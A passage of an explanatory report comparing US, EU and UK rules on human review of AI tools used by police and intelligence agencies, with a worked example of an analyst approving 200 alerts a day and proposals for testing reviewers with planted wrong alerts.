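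President Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders a new governance policy within 90 days. That deadline fell in September, and the government doesn't appear to have published a policy. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum has no protections comparable to the old framework's.

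The memorandum itself does drop these requirements, but the missing policy may restore some of them. The memorandum says that the policy should match the civilian rules where appropriate, and those rules require federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use and to provide human oversight. The memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A human on the loop could do both, so the definition doesn't require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect.

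ODNI's older directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" a tool's findings when appropriate. They must understand what each tool is suitable for, and they remain accountable for any analysis based on it. The directive doesn't require them to write down their reasons. The June memorandum doesn't name the directive, so it probably remains in force, but the directive's rules on managing risk rely on the framework that Trump rescinded.

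### European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but the ones that matter most to reviewers don't apply yet. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk tool must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the tool, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

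The high-risk list includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending, of becoming a victim of crime, or of being a security threat at the border. HART, VioGén and the border analyst's software would probably have qualified. The list mostly excludes forecasts about places, such as PRECOBS alerts, because it concerns tools that assess people.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish technical standards for complying with the act. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

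Two other parts of the act already apply to police. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since February 2025, the act has also banned tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A tool may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Police therefore can't use software that flags a 19-year-old as a future burglar because of his age, address and debts, but they can use software to help assess a man whose fingerprints they found at a burglary. An analyst who approves the alert about the 19-year-old adds no facts about a crime, so her approval shouldn't make the tool legal.

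The act excludes tools used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, so none of these protections apply to them. It does cover the same software when a police force uses it against ordinary crime.

Older EU laws fill part of the gap until 2027. A 2016 directive on police data bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly harm someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Another 2016 directive covers airline passenger data, which police search for possible terrorists and serious criminals. It requires a person to review each match individually before police act on it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice required clear criteria for these reviews and ruled out self-learning systems that change the search criteria without human review. It noted that reviewers had rejected about five in six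 matches in 2018 and 2019. This is good evidence that reviewers who handle many alerts don't always approve them, though it doesn't show how many rejections were correct.

### United Kingdom

Britain has one test for human review in policing and a much weaker one for the intelligence services. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced both by amending older legislation, and they came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

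Before the amendments to the *Data Protection Act 2018* took effect, police could make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone only if the law required or authorised it. They can now generally make such decisions if they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, still need explicit consent or legal authority. Police can skip the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable after it has taken effect.

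A decision counts as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Parliament left this phrase undefined, apart from a duty to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. The most detailed guidance is a draft by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

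- look at the case while she can still change the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- understand the system's logic and limitations
- take into account the data behind the decision

She should do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should record how she was involved.

The draft explains the general data protection rules, and police have separate ones. A court might well read the same phrase the same way in both, but a police force can't be sure. The consultation on the draft closed in May (ICO, 2026), and the ICO doesn't appear to have published a final version. Its police page, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, was under review and still described the old law. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

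Under section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a decision by MI5, MI6 or GCHQ is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. The reviewer does not have to use that opportunity. According to the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), police can also come under the intelligence services' rules during joint operations if this is necessary for national security and the Home Secretary approves.

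National policing guidance goes further than the statute, but it isn't law. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant committing forces to AI that is, among other things, transparent, explainable and accountable. ALGO-CARE, a checklist that Marion Oswald and colleagues developed from their work on HART, prompts a force to consider whether an officer keeps real discretion over the decision. A chief constable who ignored either document would face difficult questions but wouldn't be breaking the law.

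### Two hundred alerts a day

Suppose an analyst approves 200 alerts a day about airline passengers, and officers then keep each passenger off the flight. The files are one click away and she could reject any alert, but she never opens a file. The rules differ in what they require of her:

| Rules | Be present | Understand the tool | Be able to refuse | Record reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence (ICD 505) | No set point for approval | Yes, its appropriate use | Yes | No |
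| EU police (AI Act, from December 2027) | Yes, while the tool is in use | Yes, including automation bias | Yes | No, only the system's logs |
| UK police | Not always | In ICO's draft | In ICO's draft | ICO's draft: a record of her involvement |
| UK intelligence services | An opportunity is enough | No | Yes, or influence the decision | No |

If the analyst works for a British police force, her approval probably isn't meaningful involvement, because she ignores the data behind each alert. The decision then legally counts as one made by the software. This is legal only if the force either gives each passenger the safeguards, or has a valid reason to skip them and promptly reconsiders the decision. A force that believes it has a human in the loop has probably done neither, and so is breaking the law 200 times a day. If the score uses sensitive data without consent or legal authority, the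 force also breaks a second rule.

At MI5, the same behaviour would pass the test in section 96 because she had the opportunity to reject each alert. It would also pass in a police force working under MI5's rules in a joint operation.

In an EU police force, the reviewer would clearly breach the requirement to review each airline match individually. The AI Act's duty to assign competent staff wouldn't apply until December 2027. Even then, the force could argue that it had trained her and given her the authority to refuse, which she didn't use. In an EU intelligence agency, the outcome would depend mainly on national law.

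An American intelligence agency could argue that it complied with ICD 505 because the analyst could review and reject the alerts. The rescinded framework would have made this defence harder, because it also required a process to prevent overreliance. If the analyst wrote in a finished report that the passengers were probably smugglers, she would very likely violate the analytic standards, because she couldn't describe the quality of evidence she had never read.

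Her employer could detect all this in a few minutes by comparing 200 approvals with an empty access log. British police no longer have to log why someone opened a record, but they must still log when it was opened and, as far as possible, who opened it.

### Who answers for her failure

Data protection law mostly holds the organisation responsible, so a passenger suing over the missed flight would normally sue the police force. Inside an agency, more of the blame can fall on the analyst. ODNI makes staff accountable for decisions based on AI, while the White House memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for lawful use. Both rules can apply at once, but neither settles how to divide the blame when an overworked analyst approves a bad alert.

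When a reviewer makes a mistake, the fairest place to start assigning fault would be her workload. If she receives 200 alerts in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she had time to do it, and most of the fault is hers. If it takes ten, she could check only 48 alerts a day, and whoever gave her 200 had effectively decided that nobody would check the other 152. An agency could settle this in advance by timing some careful reviews, then recording the maximum number of alerts per shift and the name of the manager who approved it.

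### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can make matters worse. The 41 policies he examined restricted fully automated decisions, required that people keep discretion, or required that their involvement be meaningful. All of them depended on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which Green thought people mostly can't do, based on experiments like those described earlier.

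Green argues that requiring human review when the reviewer can't do the job makes a flawed tool look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the developer shift the blame for the tool's mistakes to the reviewer.

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings were secret. In 2016, the state's supreme court ruled that judges could use such scores if they received written warnings about the tool's limits and the score didn't determine the sentence. The court had no evidence that judges who read the warnings would give a wrong score less weight.

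The new British police rules create a similar incentive. A passenger is entitled to the safeguards only if the decision was automated, so a force that adds a reviewer whose involvement counts as meaningful no longer has to tell the passenger about the decision or let them contest it under these rules. This is fair if the reviewer catches mistakes, but the passenger is worse off if the reviewer only appears to catch them.

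Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. Staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow faulty scores, and the reviewers of European airline data rejected most matches. But a weaker claim is enough to support his policy argument: agencies usually don't know whether their reviewers can catch a particular tool's mistakes, and the rules let them use the tool anyway.

### Testing the reviewer before the tool goes live

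One reply to Green is that agencies can test reviewers on old alerts with known outcomes before using a tool, much as they could test a training course. Green largely agrees. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before they adopt the tool. The remaining disagreement is about what an agency should do if its reviewers fail. The agency may prefer to add a training course and go ahead, but under Green's proposal it couldn't use the tool until it had evidence that the oversight worked.

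A small test can identify a reviewer who approves everything. Suppose testers mix ten wrong alerts into a day's 200. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of wrong alerts would approve all ten only about once in 170,000 tests, while one who catches 20% would do so about once in nine. Testers would need several dozen wrong alerts to tell whether a reviewer catches 60% or 80%.

The test should use the real workload and last for weeks, because a reviewer who knows she is being tested for an afternoon will open files she might otherwise skip. Even a test that long can't show how she will do after a year with a tool that is nearly always right, so the agency would have to repeat it after deployment and have the authority to suspend the tool if her results fell too far.

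### Who would test it in secret

The public can't review a tool whose existence is classified, so someone with a security clearance has to review it instead. Under ICD 505, each US intelligence agency audits its own AI, and its own staff can review the results. These staff know the tool and the targets best, but they work for the people who chose the tool.

To fix this, the 2024 framework required an evaluation by a reviewing authority that hadn't helped develop the system. But it suggested the agency's chief AI officer as a possible evaluator. The same officer normally chaired the board that received the evaluation, could waive the requirements, and was responsible for removing barriers to AI use. An agency could therefore have followed the framework without anyone outside its AI programme checking the result.

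Inspectors general would be a better choice in the United States. They have clearances and don't report to the managers who bought the tool, although presidents can dismiss them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The same month, his administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and the board lost its quorum. The congressional intelligence committees can demand results but have few staff who could run such a test.

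The June memorandum also orders the Pentagon and ODNI to produce, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI and to publish them "where appropriate". The order covers only tests of the AI systems, though the methods would be a natural place to include a test of human reviewers.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has audited several British police forces' use of facial recognition and published summaries, according to its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026). National security exemptions can keep the ICO out of intelligence work, where the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has inspectors with access to secret systems. That access may not be enough. In 2023 a tribunal found that MI5 had held some people's data unlawfully for years before it told the commissioner about the problem in 2019. An inspector who reads an agency's description of its human review could similarly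 miss that reviewers are approving the tool's output without checking it.

Under the AI Act, when a police force develops its own high-risk tool, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with the right clearance may see them. This is a practical model that a government could extend to intelligence agencies. It could also let the inspectors test reviewers by planting wrong alerts, without telling managers which ones they were.

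The inspectors could then publish the share of wrong alerts that reviewers caught, without revealing any source or target. An agency might object that a low figure would encourage smugglers. If so, the inspectors could give the figure to the legislature's intelligence committee and publish only whether the agency met a standard set before the test.
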